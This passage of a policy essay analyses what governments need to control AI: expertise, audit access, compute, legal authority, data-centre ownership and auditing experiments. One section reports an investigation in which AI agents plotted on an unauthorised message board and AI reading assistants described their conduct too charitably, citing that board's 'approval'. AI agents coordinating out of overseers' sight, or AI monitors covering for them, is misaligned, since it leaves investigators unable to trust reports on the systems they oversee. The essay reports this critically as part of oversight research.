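Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for information capture in written public comments to US agencies. They collected 2,664 substantive comments on 40 proposed AI rules and requests for information, used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, and sorted the commenters by type. Business comments contained less evidence than other comments of the same length, although they should have contained the most citations if companies were flooding regulators with technical evidence. Universities, civil society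 groups and government bodies cited significantly more research and legal sources.

Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means to information capture. This is evidence against the simplest version of the worry, but capture is easiest to see and answer in public comments. The study counted citations without measuring whether officials believed them, and it could not cover private meetings. A company also doesn't need to cite anything if it is the only source of facts about its own model. In an earlier survey that the paper describes, 115 former US Environmental Protection Agency officials said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations, which a developer can supply but an outsider often can't.

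In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) draws a different lesson from capture and argues that governments should mostly avoid writing rules for AI, because agencies lack the knowledge to write good ones and large technology companies will shape whatever they write. Dickinson would instead rely on general law about fraud, negligence and contracts, and let courts adapt it case by case. Courts have one advantage here, because a judge can order a company to hand over documents. But a lawsuit normally starts after somebody has been harmed, and the judge has to rely on expert witnesses to explain the model, so the courts would have the information problem that agencies have now.

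Hiring technical experts doesn't necessarily make an agency stricter. In The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Policy and Practice on AI's Frontier*, John Nay and Troy Paredes urge agencies to employ engineers and AI researchers alongside their lawyers, and expect this to make regulators more comfortable changing rules to accommodate AI. Both work for Norm Ai, a company that sells AI, so they have an interest in accommodating rules, but they may well be right. An agency that understands a system can drop a pointless requirement as well as add a necessary one, and either way it has more control over the result.

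### Hiring the skill from outside

A government that lacks expertise could buy it. Hadfield and Clark propose a market of private regulators. The government would set the outcomes it wants and license firms to achieve them, and AI companies would have to buy oversight from one of these firms. A private regulator could pay higher salaries than a ministry can, and might develop better tests because it competes with other regulators.

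Hadfield and Clark accept that officials would still need in-house expertise to oversee the private regulators, and that capture would remain a risk. AI companies would choose and pay their own regulators, and would presumably prefer lenient ones. To notice that a licensed regulator has become lenient, the government has to repeat some of its tests, which takes contributory expertise.

Governments can also borrow staff. Von Knebel reviews secondments, in which private-sector staff work temporarily for a public body, along with advisory panels and regulatory sandboxes, where companies test products under supervision and relaxed rules. Canada, for instance, plans to bring 50 leaders from technology, finance, science and other sectors into its public service.

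The evidence on such exchanges is mixed. Commissioners who later took jobs in industry became more supportive of industry in their final year in office. But some studies find that companies prefer to hire regulators who were tougher than average, which would give officials a reason to become good at the job. More importantly, von Knebel points out that when a secondment ends, the knowledge leaves with the person unless permanent staff have learned it. A government that keeps borrowing staff can therefore become more dependent over time.

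### Understanding without power

A regulator may understand a model well and still have no power to act on what it finds. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models and has published its own testing software, but as of early 2026 it could access models only with the developers' agreement and couldn't demand changes or block a release. Rost therefore rates the UK arrangement as "failing" on corrigibility, meaning the power to correct or halt a system from outside, and gives the top rating to the Food and Drug Administration, which can recall a device.

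A developer might still fix a fault that AISI finds, because it wants a product that works. If the repair is expensive or would delay a release, though, the government has no way to require it. Audit access and technical skill let a government work out what to demand, but it needs legal authority to make the demand binding.

Power alone is more useful than understanding alone for stopping an AI system. Rost points out that a regulator can order a shutdown without knowing anything about the system's internal architecture. That regulator has real control, but will use it badly if it can't tell a dangerous model from a harmless one. Shutting down a model that hospitals rely on may do more damage than the model would. Ignorance is a more direct obstacle to changing a model. In the example of the wrong painkiller doses, the health ministry has to specify a repair and then check that the company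 has made it.

### When audits become paperwork

An audit can also become a routine in which the company produces documents and the regulator files them. Hadfield and Clark note that nearly all Western AI regulation so far is management-based, meaning companies assess their own risks and write their own plans to manage them. Under the EU's AI Act, most providers of high-risk systems can certify their own compliance. An inspector who checks a company against its own plan may find everything in order even if the plan omits the main danger.

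The quarterly summaries in California and New York are open to the same criticism. Kwon and Casper point out that both laws require summaries rather than the underlying test results, and that neither provides a way to verify them, so the regulator has to rely on the company's description. Incident reports, due within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California, are harder to turn into a formality because they concern specific events, but they arrive after something has gone wrong.

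Kwon and Casper suggest asking for the evaluation data and methods, and requiring companies to keep inspectable logs of changes to their models. They also want penalties large enough to matter and protection for whistleblowers, since employees may be the only people who know about a violation. These reforms would make audits much more informative, but they would also give regulators far more to read, and Kwon and Casper list the staff needed to interpret it among the costs. An agency that can barely review summaries would gain little from the raw data.

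### Why testing needs compute

Auditors need computing power of their own, so the case for auditing can't be fully separated from the case for compute. They need it partly because rare misbehavior takes many runs to detect. If a model misbehaves once in every 1,000 runs, an auditor needs about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. If each run has an AI agent working on a long task and uses two million tokens, the test takes six billion tokens. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, testing a single scenario costs $60,000.

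Reading the results takes computing power too. Three researchers investigated the Hugging Face attack, two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that they found about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, with as much text as 10,000 novels, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. If each researcher read a novel's worth a day, the transcripts alone would take the three of them about nine years. They had six days on OpenAI's premises, so they used AI models to do most of the reading, which consumed $400,000 worth of API credits that OpenAI supplied.

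Some of the AI readers adopted the point of view of the agents they were investigating and described the agents' conduct too charitably. One suggested that a colleague's concern about an attacker was overstated, partly because the attacker had "approval from the board", which was an unauthorised message board where the agents had been plotting. Ryan Greenblatt, the investigator from Redwood Research, half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation". Catching errors like this took people with contributory expertise, and more credits wouldn't have replaced them.

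At a panel on 2 September 2026, Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law warned of a "tokenocracy", in which only people with tokens and chips can do the research needed to hold AI companies accountable. Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026) reports Frazier as saying that the outside evaluators in the Hugging Face investigation were unpaid, lacked some of the relevant files, and depended on credits from the company they were examining. Johannes Bauer, a former chief economist at the US Federal Communications Commission, called for a new public body like the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress until losing its funding in 1995.

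Frazier's worry is more serious for universities and nonprofits than for governments. For a state considering spending billions on data centres, $400,000 is a small sum. At $2 an hour per chip, it would rent about 1,200 H100s for a week. A public agency with a modest cluster could run an open-weight model to read an auditor's transcripts, without asking the developer for credits or sending sensitive records to another AI company. This may be one of the better uses for a public data centre, though it needs only a tiny part of one.

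Tests of a closed model would still run on the developer's servers, where the developer could see the agency's queries and close the agency's account. More computing power also would not have produced the files that the Hugging Face investigators lacked. Frazier said it is still unclear how far the hack reached into OpenAI's own systems. A full investigation would also trace the behaviour to particular training runs, and METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

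## How to tell which bottleneck binds

Compute, audit access, technical skill and legal authority all seem to help a government control AI, so evidence that one of them helps doesn't show that it is the bottleneck. Economists face the same problem when they advise poor countries, which may lack roads, schools, credit and reliable courts and can't afford to fix everything. They call a bottleneck a "binding constraint", and whether a shortage binds depends partly on how the inputs combine.

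### Three ways to combine inputs

In the simplest model, a government has only as much control as its weakest input allows. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, calls this the weakest-link rule. A sea wall works this way, because water comes in over the lowest section however high the others are. Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, treat a state's ability and its legitimacy in much the same way. They call legitimacy without ability "institutional impotence" and don't think more legitimacy would cure it. Under this rule, a government should spend only on its weakest input until that input catches up with the next weakest.

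In the second model the inputs multiply, so improving any of them helps a little, improving the lowest helps most, and if any of them is zero, the total is zero.

In the third model, one input can replace another. Lippolis (2022), in *Diagnostics for Industrialisation*, explains that economists comparing growth across countries long assumed that a high value of one factor could make up for a low value of another. The Government AI Readiness Index used to make the same assumption. According to *Data Critique*, its final score was the plain average of three "pillars", so a country that scored 90, 90 and 0 would have got 60, the same as a country with 60 on all three. If inputs can replace each other, a government should buy whichever is cheapest.

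Other cases fall in between. In a later correction, Hirshleifer ranks the contributions from smallest to largest and gives each a weight. Equal weights produce a simple sum, and putting all the weight on the smallest produces the weakest-link rule.

Whether one resource can make up for a lack of another probably depends on the kind of control. To keep an open-weight model running, a government needs the weights, chips and staff, and none of these can replace another. To stop a closed model, authority over either the developer or the cloud companies that run it might be enough.

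### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a government trying to correct faulty AI systems has a 0.9 chance of noticing a faulty system, then a 0.2 chance of understanding the fault well enough to know what to demand, and then a 0.8 chance of enforcing the demand. Out of 1,000 faulty systems, it notices 900, understands 180 and corrects 144, so its overall chance of success is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.144.

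The government could now either perfect its enforcement or double its understanding. The three models value these options differently:

| How the inputs combine | Now | Enforcement raised to 1 | Understanding raised to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weakest sets the total | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| They multiply | 0.144 | 0.18 | 0.288 |
| One can replace another (average) | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

These three chances are for successive steps, so they should be multiplied. Doubling understanding from 0.2 to 0.4 therefore adds four times as much to the overall chance as raising enforcement from 0.8 to 1. Ranking governments by average score would miss this difference, because each option adds 0.2 to one input.

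An extra 0.1 of understanding raises the chance of success by 0.072, while an extra 0.1 of enforcement raises it by 0.018. Understanding is therefore the better investment unless the same increase costs more than four times as much as it does for enforcement. It could, since good testers take years to hire and train.

Even if compute records made noticing and enforcing perfect, this government's chance of success would rise only to 0.2. But this result depends entirely on the invented numbers. If the chance of noticing were 0.2 and the chance of understanding 0.9, compute records would help more than experts.

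### Why success rates can't separate access from skill

Understanding a system takes both access and skill, so the 0.2 in the example could be an access score of 0.5 multiplied by a skill score of 0.4.

A second government might have excellent staff (1.0) but get almost no information from developers (0.2). A third might see everything (1.0) but understand little of it (0.2). All three governments correct 144 faulty systems out of 1,000. The second should spend its money on access, because it would gain nothing from better staff, and the third should do the reverse. Nobody could use their success rates to tell them apart, even with exact figures for noticing and enforcing. To find out whether access or skill is the bottleneck, someone has to change one and hold the other constant.

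The first government is short of both access and skill. If it got full access and left skill at 0.4, its chance of success would double to 0.288. Raising access to 0.7 and skill to 0.6 instead, a smaller total increase, would bring the chance to about 0.30. Lippolis reports a similar objection from the economist Rodriguez, who asks why a country should remove one constraint completely rather than halve two. When two inputs are about equally scarce, looking for a single bottleneck can lead a government to spend badly.

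### Tests for a binding constraint

*Growth Diagnostics* (Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco, 2005) looks for the bottleneck in how people behave when something is scarce, and the first sign that a shortage binds is a high price. In October 2001 the average real lending rate was about 45% in Brazil, the highest among the Latin American countries compared, and about 6% in El Salvador, the lowest. Brazilian firms wanted far more capital than they could get, while banks in El Salvador had money to spare and firms there had few profitable projects to spend it on. Comparing savings rates would have produced the same advice for both countries, because both had low savings in the 1990s.

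A second sign that an input is the bottleneck is that results improve a lot when it becomes more plentiful. Salvadorans abroad began sending home much more money, which could have paid for new investment, but total investment hardly changed. This again suggests that a lack of savings was not holding the country back.

People also work to get around a binding constraint. The Dominican Republic had weak institutions, but its closed tourist resorts used private security and infrastructure, and its export factories operated under special rules. The economy grew quickly for a decade. *Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice* (Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner, 2008) later systematised the method. *Constraints Analysis*, a guide from the Millennium Challenge Corporation (MCC), a US aid agency, draws four questions from that work. The fourth is whether businesses that don't need the scarce input do well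 while those that do need it struggle.

Prices are harder to interpret for AI oversight. AI chips are expensive because companies want them, so their price doesn't show whether chips give governments control. Government salaries can be too low to reflect a shortage of technical skill. Dickinson notes that US agencies have a severe shortage of staff with AI expertise and can't offer competitive pay. The Atlantic Council, a think tank, also lists limits on pay among the agencies' problems. Consultants' fees for testing AI, or the time that technical posts stay empty, would be better measures. Access has no market price, but a government may make concessions to get it, such as promising to keep its findings secret.

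MCC points out that low supply doesn't show that a shortage binds unless demand is also strong. An agency with no right to inspect models may employ few engineers because they would have nothing to do. Lippolis cites a criticism by Aghion and Durlauf that the method can't handle cases where supply and demand are both missing. A new AI regulator with neither engineers nor the powers that would give them work would be such a case, and the price test would not reveal a problem.

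The response test is more promising. For example, a researcher can check whether a government that opens a data centre can then do something it couldn't do before. But too many other things change at the same time for the result to be conclusive. Experiments have an advantage here because a researcher can give some auditors more access than others and keep the rest of the task the same.

Governments already use some workarounds. An agency that borrows staff from industry or relies on private auditors is probably short of technical skill, and one that tests models only by agreement with the developers lacks a right of access. A government that rents foreign cloud capacity is working around a lack of domestic chips. But MCC's test is whether a workaround carries significant costs or risks, so if renting is cheap and reliable, the lack of domestic chips may not matter much.

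The rules a regulator enforces can help show whether it lacks technical skill. Some rules, such as a deadline for registering a model, take little technical judgement to enforce. Others, such as a requirement that a safety assessment be adequate, take a lot. If a regulator regularly enforces the deadline but never questions an assessment, it probably lacks skill. If it enforces neither, the problem is more likely to be something other than skill.

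The binding bottleneck can also change. As the Dominican economy grew, its banks grew beyond what a weak regulator could supervise, and after a banking crisis in 2002 the state took on losses worth more than 20% of GDP. In the invented example, once understanding reaches 0.8, improving enforcement helps as much as improving understanding further.

### What each explanation predicts

Rodrik (2010), in *Diagnostics before Prescription*, recommends asking what signal you would see if a particular constraint were the binding one. The table applies this test to four combinations of inputs and gives a real case that comes close to each.

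| Case | If compute is the bottleneck | If audit access is the bottleneck | If technical skill is the bottleneck | If legal authority is the bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much compute, little legal authority over the developer (countries hosting data centres during the June 2026 order) | The host has a say in whether models keep running | Hosting makes no difference | Hosting makes no difference | The developer's home state decides, wherever the chips are |
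| Legal authority without skill (New York's enforcement record) | Enforcement improves once the regulator has chips for testing | Enforcement improves once companies must hand over more | The regulator misses violations that experts find in the same records | The regulator enforces well with the staff it has |
| Skill without a right of access (AISI and CAISI) | Results depend on the agency's computing budget | Results depend on how much developers choose to show | Good staff find the main faults even through queries alone | The agency finds faults, but developers can ignore it |
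| The same access with different skill (auditing experiments) | Teams with more computing power find more | All teams find about the same | More skilled teams find more | No prediction |

Real cases fit the table imperfectly. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* points out that no statute authorises CAISI. An agency without its own legal basis is poorly placed to demand anything, so CAISI belongs in the third row, although it sits inside a department with strong powers. Access and legal authority also overlap, since a government usually gets a right to inspect by passing a law.

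No single case can show which input is the bottleneck. Evidence from the host countries can count against compute, but it can't show which of the other three inputs matters most. It can also help test whether one input can replace another. If a country with many data centres but no authority over the developer can bargain its way to control, compute has made up for the missing authority. Auditing experiments can separate access from skill, but they don't include developers who refuse to obey an order. Rodrik warns that evidence rarely settles such questions, though it often rules out some of the possible answers.

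### What could mislead

A regulator that does nothing may lack skill or power, or the politicians who oversee it may not want it to act. In the worked example, if the government is willing to act on only half of the faults it understands, its chance of success falls from 0.144 to 0.072. An observer who ignored political will might conclude that its staff were half as skilled as they are.

*Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a study of how US states govern AI, shows why the bottleneck can be hard to identify. One interviewee said that commitments had to wait because they demanded too much "effort and human capacity" from the people who would carry them out. The study adds that industry influence and a desire for economic growth may also play a part. In North Carolina, the executive could create inventories of AI systems and oversight teams on its own, but public enforcement needed the legislature.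 Weak enforcement there could reflect any of these causes. The best evidence of a real bottleneck comes from governments that visibly tried to act and failed.

Alliances with the developer's home state can also make it hard to tell which resource gives a government control. A close ally of the United States may find it easier to buy American chips, hire people from American companies and get early access to their models. It would then have compute, skill, access and some control, all because of the alliance. This makes it particularly hard to compare Britain with the EU, because any difference in how American developers treat them may have more to do with diplomacy than with the quality of their testers.

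The choice of cases also creates problems. In *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) compare the AI policies of seven countries and the EU. They chose these cases to cover different levels of technical capacity and forms of governance, and warn that the selection isn't representative of governments in general. Public episodes are even less representative, because a quiet request that a developer grants at once rarely makes the news.

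Developers also influence which agencies get access to their models. If they prefer agencies with good testers, skilled agencies will have more access, and it will be hard to tell whether skill or access produced the results. Looking only at successful governments is also misleading. A government that succeeded with little legal authority must have been strong in something else, perhaps skill, so authority and skill will look like substitutes in this group, even if each makes the other more effective and most governments that lacked either one failed.

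## Surveys of who owns and runs the world's AI data centres

Whether hosting a data centre gives a government a say over AI depends on which chips are in the building, who runs it, and how easily customers could move their work elsewhere. Cloud companies keep the number of chips at each site confidential, so researchers have to use substitutes, such as the number of sites or the investment companies have announced.

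### Counting cloud regions

Lehdonvirta and colleagues took the first census of AI computing in the public cloud, meaning capacity that any customer can rent. They counted cloud regions, which are groups of connected data centres that a provider sells as one location. In October 2023 they checked the websites of Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent to see which of Nvidia's main AI chips a customer could rent in each region. They found 187 regions in 39 countries, and 101 of those regions offered AI chips. China had 27 of the 101, the United States 22, and the rest of the world 52.

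The paper then sorted countries into three groups by their best chip. The United States, China and 15 other countries formed the "Compute North", which offered the A100 or the newer H100, chips that developers used for training. Another 13 countries, the "Compute South", had only the V100 from 2017, which is better suited to running finished models. All remaining countries fell into the "Compute Desert".

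According to Lehdonvirta and colleagues, a Compute North government could demand an audit before a developer starts training on its territory, and a Compute South government could at least decide which models run there. But they also found, in interviews with ten experts, that developers could usually send training jobs to American regions without losing much performance, so a country that insists on an audit may lose the job. Companies have more reason to run a model near its users, at least for products such as voice assistants, where a distant server causes a noticeable delay. The delay matters less for a text chatbot, which can run on another continent. A host government therefore probably has more influence over running models than over training them.

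The census also missed a lot. Finland counted as a Compute Desert because none of the six providers rented out Nvidia chips there, yet it hosted LUMI, a European public supercomputer with 11,912 chips from Nvidia's competitor AMD. The United Arab Emirates was also counted as one, and it now has a one-gigawatt AI data centre under construction. Even so, the OECD's *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence* uses the count of regions as an indicator for comparing economies. The OECD's newer data page, *AI compute*, counts availability zones, the smaller units that make up a region, which gives a finer map but still doesn't show how many chips are in each zone.

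### Territory, operator and chip supplier

In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025) repeated the earlier survey with three European providers added, which brought coverage to about 70% of the global market. They examined separately how much AI compute is on a country's territory, which country's companies own the data centres, and which country's companies supply the chips.

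Counting AI data centres by location gives a very different result from counting them by operator. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that researchers found 132 regions with AI chips in 33 countries, including 27 in the EU, 26 in the United States and 22 in China. American companies operated 87 of the 132, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded*. At least 61 of the American-run regions must therefore be outside the United States, and European companies can run at most six of the EU's 27.

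Dependence on American chips is even greater. According to a summary by Voronoi, a site that publishes charts, the study found that US companies supply over 95% of AI accelerators, and that only the United States and China have any from domestic suppliers. If a country needs data centres on its own territory and a domestic operator to count as "compute sovereign", only the United States, China and a handful of European countries qualify. The census left out smaller local providers, and including them might add a few more countries.

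Counting regions badly understates the American lead, because a region with a few hundred old chips counts as much as one with tens of thousands of new ones. The United States hosts 20% of the AI regions in this census. *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, a Tony Blair Institute paper (Song, Tsukioka and colleagues, 2026), cites Epoch AI figures showing that the country hosts about 75% of the world's AI computing power, against 15% for China.

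### Weighting data centres by investment

Richardson and colleagues accounted for project size by weighting each project by its investment value. They used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to look for "sovereign compute projects" in 193 countries, then reviewed the results by hand. They recorded 775 existing and planned projects outside the United States, worth $360 billion in total. The data end in the third quarter of 2024.

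| Nationality of operator | Share of all projects | Share of all investment | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese (including in China) | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Domestic, in other countries | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Unknown | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies ran fewer than one in five projects, but these included many of the most expensive. Richardson and colleagues conclude that foreign companies operated projects accounting for about 53% of the investment. This figure seems slightly too high, because it combines the American and Chinese shares even though most of the Chinese share is in China, where those companies are domestic. Counting Chinese companies as foreign only outside China gives about 49% foreign and 15% domestic.

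The unknown operators affect the results more. If all of them were American, the American share of investment would be 84% instead of 48%. Among projects with a known operator, the share is 75%. Richardson and colleagues suggest that their figure for the American share may be too low for this reason. But they began with a list of well-known operators, most of them American or Chinese, so a local telecoms company was probably more likely than Microsoft to be recorded as "unknown".

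Investment is also an imperfect measure of compute. Construction costs vary between countries, large buyers get discounts, and some planned data centres never open. About 12% of the projects had reported setbacks, rising to 30% in Malaysia and Pakistan.

The paper's most striking estimate combines these results with a figure from Synergy Research Group, which puts 54% of the world's computing capacity in the United States. If American companies operate 48% of the rest, the US government could claim authority over about three quarters of the total:

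0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48 = 0.76

For AI data centres, the same method gives an American share of 80%. Its weak point is China, which has a lot of compute but few projects in the dataset. The Epoch AI figures allow a rough check. If American companies operate nothing in China and 56% of AI compute in other foreign countries, their share is 0.75 + 0.10 × 0.56, or about 81%. This supports the 80% estimate reasonably well, although both calculations rely on the same 56%.

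### When the operator or the chips are foreign

The CLOUD Act applies to American operators even when their data centres are abroad. In June 2025, a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, whether he could guarantee under oath that the company would never hand French citizens' data to the US government without French approval. He said he could not, but added that no such transfer had ever happened.

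An order to suspend a service would stop an AI system, while a demand for data would not. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to fight any such order affecting Europe in court, but the promise doesn't help a customer such as a hospital if the company loses. Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026), in the Stanford HAI review *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, read these commitments as an admission that European customers are still exposed to American jurisdiction.

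The United States can also set conditions before the chips arrive. American export controls on Nvidia chips delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer. In the Emirates, the AI company G42 owns the physical infrastructure, while Microsoft has operational control, according to Tanner and colleagues. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* recounts that Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42 in 2024 required G42, among other conditions, to end its partnerships with Huawei and other Chinese technology firms. G42 got advanced Nvidia chips and OpenAI's models only after accepting such terms.

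The G42 case is better evidence of control than any of the surveys, because the company changed its behaviour to satisfy a foreign government. G42 owned and hosted the data centres but still had to give up its Chinese partners. However, the United States applied this pressure while it could still refuse to deliver the chips.

### What "sovereign" packages provide

American companies now market products as a way to reduce this dependence. Nvidia sells "AI factories", complete data centres that can take as little as 90 days to set up, and Meinhardt and colleagues found them in 25 countries. Sales of "sovereign AI" reportedly bring Nvidia about $30 billion, or 14% of its revenue. Microsoft, Google and Amazon sell sovereign clouds, which the review divides into three tiers. The table compares them with a government running an open-weight model on its own servers. The last column is an inference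 from how each arrangement works.

| Arrangement | Who runs it | Protection against foreign demands for data | If the American supplier withdraws |
|---|---|---|---|
| American cloud with extra controls | The American company | The customer can hold the encryption keys, but the company remains under US jurisdiction | The service stops |
| Partner-run cloud, such as France's S3NS (Google technology) or Bleu (Microsoft technology) | A local company | Stronger, because the operator is not American | The service can continue for a time without updates |
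| Disconnected cloud | Security-cleared local staff | Strongest of the three, if the disconnection is real | The service can continue, but updates and spare parts become a problem |
| Open-weight model on government servers | The government | No cloud company holds the data | The model keeps running until the hardware wears out |

Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud falls between the first two tiers. Staff who live in the EU run it separately from Amazon's other data centres, but Amazon owns it through German subsidiaries. Meinhardt and colleagues therefore judge its legal protection narrower than that of the French partnerships. They also question how disconnected the third tier is, since European defence agencies rely heavily on American cloud companies.

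The packages help most with privacy and somewhat with continuity, but they do little for a government that wants to change a model. OpenAI for Countries, which had 18 initiatives under way in June 2026, adapts ChatGPT to local languages and sometimes to local data, but the customer can't inspect or modify the underlying system. A government that buys an AI factory can fine-tune open-weight models on it, but will have to rewrite a lot of code if it later switches from Nvidia to AMD or Intel.

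Customers also depend on the supplier's business plans. OpenAI shelved its Stargate UK data-centre project on its own initiative, not on a foreign government's orders. Meinhardt and colleagues call this a sharp blow to Britain's sovereign AI ambitions.

Stanford HAI has received money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and one of the review's authors is a consultant to Google. The review's advice that governments should accept some dependence on American companies probably suits these sponsors, though it also concludes, against their interests, that these products often rearrange dependence instead of ending it.

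### Public compute in Europe and Britain

The EU wants to reduce its dependence through regulation and construction. Its proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would set four levels of sovereignty, with stricter requirements for European ownership and location as the work becomes more sensitive. Huynh explains that the Act would effectively keep non-European companies out of the most sensitive work, which would mean higher costs and less capable services in the near term. For ordinary work it would mostly require companies to keep data in Europe, so American providers would probably continue to dominate that market.

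European providers can't easily replace the large American cloud companies. AI chips are so expensive that they have to run almost constantly to pay for themselves, and defence and healthcare customers don't provide enough work. A study from the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, finds that many of the largest new cloud companies therefore rent spare capacity to the American companies they are supposed to replace. A law that reserves sensitive work for European companies would help them, but public agencies would have to buy much more computing.

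The EU also plans seven "gigafactories", large AI data centres that will together cost about €30 billion, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (November 2026). Assuming each H100 or equivalent costs €40,000, including the building and networking, €30 billion would buy 750,000 chips, just under 4% of the current world total. Divided evenly, that is about 107,000 chips per site, enough to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in roughly four weeks.

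The gigafactories would be large enough for a single training run of a frontier model. They would leave less room for experiments and failed attempts, which use most of AI companies' compute, and the EU would still need a team that knows how to build such a model. If the EU has the chips but no competitive model appears, the cause will probably be a shortage of skilled people or of customers. The gigafactories would also give the Commission no new power over a model that an American company trains in Texas.

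Britain's programme is more modest. Its AI Research Resource gives computing time to researchers and smaller companies, and a Sovereign AI Unit has up to £500 million to strengthen the country's AI capabilities. Tanner and colleagues say Britain is strong in research and safety testing but still depends on foreign chips, cloud companies and frontier models. Public compute like this may help the government control AI mainly by training people, some of whom could later work for a regulator or AISI.

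### The case for a reserve

The best argument for public compute is that it keeps essential services running. Song and colleagues think countries need some domestic capacity for healthcare, public administration and national security, but that governments often exaggerate how much they need.

A rough calculation suggests they are right. Suppose 500,000 civil servants each use 100,000 tokens a day on the 200-billion-parameter open-weight model from the earlier examples. At two operations per parameter for each token, this comes to 2 × 10²² operations a day. If an H100 performs 10¹⁴ useful operations a second when running a model, the work needs about 2,300 chips on average, or perhaps 9,300 at busy hours. At €40,000 each, 9,300 chips would cost around €370 million, little more than 1% of the gigafactory budget.

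Such a reserve could also strengthen a government's bargaining position. García-Herrero and Dutta argue that rules without any fallback capacity "can be disregarded precisely when they matter most", because whoever controls the compute or the models can withhold them. They want countries to pool a small amount of compute, enough to make their rules credible and their dependence reversible. For example, a regulator's threat to suspend a foreign chatbot is more believable if hospitals can switch to a public server instead of cancelling appointments.

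This is a serious argument, and the surveys don't count against it, because they cover what governments have, not what they could threaten to do with it. But the developer has no reason to take the threat seriously unless the reserve works, and that requires people to move the hospital's software over in advance, test the model on real tasks and repeat this whenever the software or the model changes.

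Hosting a private data centre also gives a government some bargaining power, since the company can't move the building if taxes go up. This advantage weakens as the chips age and the host needs foreign permission for new ones. A government that seized the building would get the chips, but not the right to use any closed model that ran on them.

Tanner and colleagues recommend "managed interdependence", in which a country accepts that it will depend on others and tries to make that dependence safer. For each part of the AI supply chain, a government asks how much damage a disruption would do, whether it could improve its position within three to five years, whether other suppliers exist, and whether contracts or technical design could reduce the risk. This is sensible advice for a benefits office, which could keep its data in a portable format and test a second provider every year. It helps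 less with advanced chips, because most of the alternative suppliers are also American. Tanner and colleagues work at institutes that receive donations from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, all of which would benefit if governments stopped trying to replace them.

Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, put the idea into a formal model. A government divides its budget between data, compute, models and "norms", meaning local values and languages. Spending *x* on compute produces a capacity of

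C = 1 − e^(−ax)

where *a* measures how well the country turns money into capacity, through good institutions, suppliers and project management. If *a* is 1 and the unit is a billion euros, the first billion raises capacity from 0 to 0.63, the second adds 0.23 and the third only 0.09. The government should therefore keep moving money to whichever area would gain most from the next euro. A country with weaker institutions, where *a* is 0.5, gets only 0.39 from its first billion.

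In this model, skill determines how much the compute is worth. The model also includes a bonus for having data and compute together, which disappears if either is zero. But the overall score is a weighted sum, so a country can make up for having no control over AI models by buying more chips. This is surely wrong for a government that wants to correct a closed AI model. Singh and Sengupta haven't measured *a* for any country, so their model is useful for organising the argument but can't be used to decide how much to spend.

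### Legal reach and actual control

Richardson and colleagues say that their 76% figure measures possible legal claims, and they expect that the US government would often have to negotiate with the host country before using one. Nobody has published a survey of actual control, which would count government orders instead of data centres. It would show how often governments asked operators for records or told them to suspend a customer, how often the operators complied, and what happened when two governments disagreed.

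The surveys weaken the claim that hosting data centres is enough to give a government control, because many host countries depend on foreign companies to run the centres and on foreign suppliers for the chips inside them.

China's government has considerable control over AI at home despite a shortage of compute. Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its chips use more energy for the same work.

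China's shortage of compute makes it harder for Chinese companies to train and run large models. It hasn't prevented the government from requiring them to register public chatbots before launch, because the developers and most of the cloud operators are Chinese companies under its authority. A country therefore doesn't need the most compute to control the AI companies within its borders. We can't tell from China's case whether a government needs domestic operators, because China has both domestic operators and strong legal authority over developers. Malaysia has many data centres but neither of these advantages, and more chips would not give it either one.

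## Experiments on what auditors can find

Experiments can show what a government would learn about an AI system if it had more access or better staff, which surveys of data centres can't. Researchers plant a fault in a model, keep it secret from a group of auditors and see who finds it. The researchers can then check what the auditors missed, unlike in a real audit, where nobody knows.

### What each level of access permits

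At the start of 2024, outsiders who audited a leading company's model could usually do little more than send it questions and read a short document from the developer. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes the access these auditors lacked. It adds two categories of its own, "de facto white-box" and outside-the-box access, to the black-, grey- and white-box levels familiar from software testing.

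| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers to the auditor's own questions | Run standard tests and try to provoke bad answers |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each word in an answer | Use the probabilities to guide the search for bad answers |
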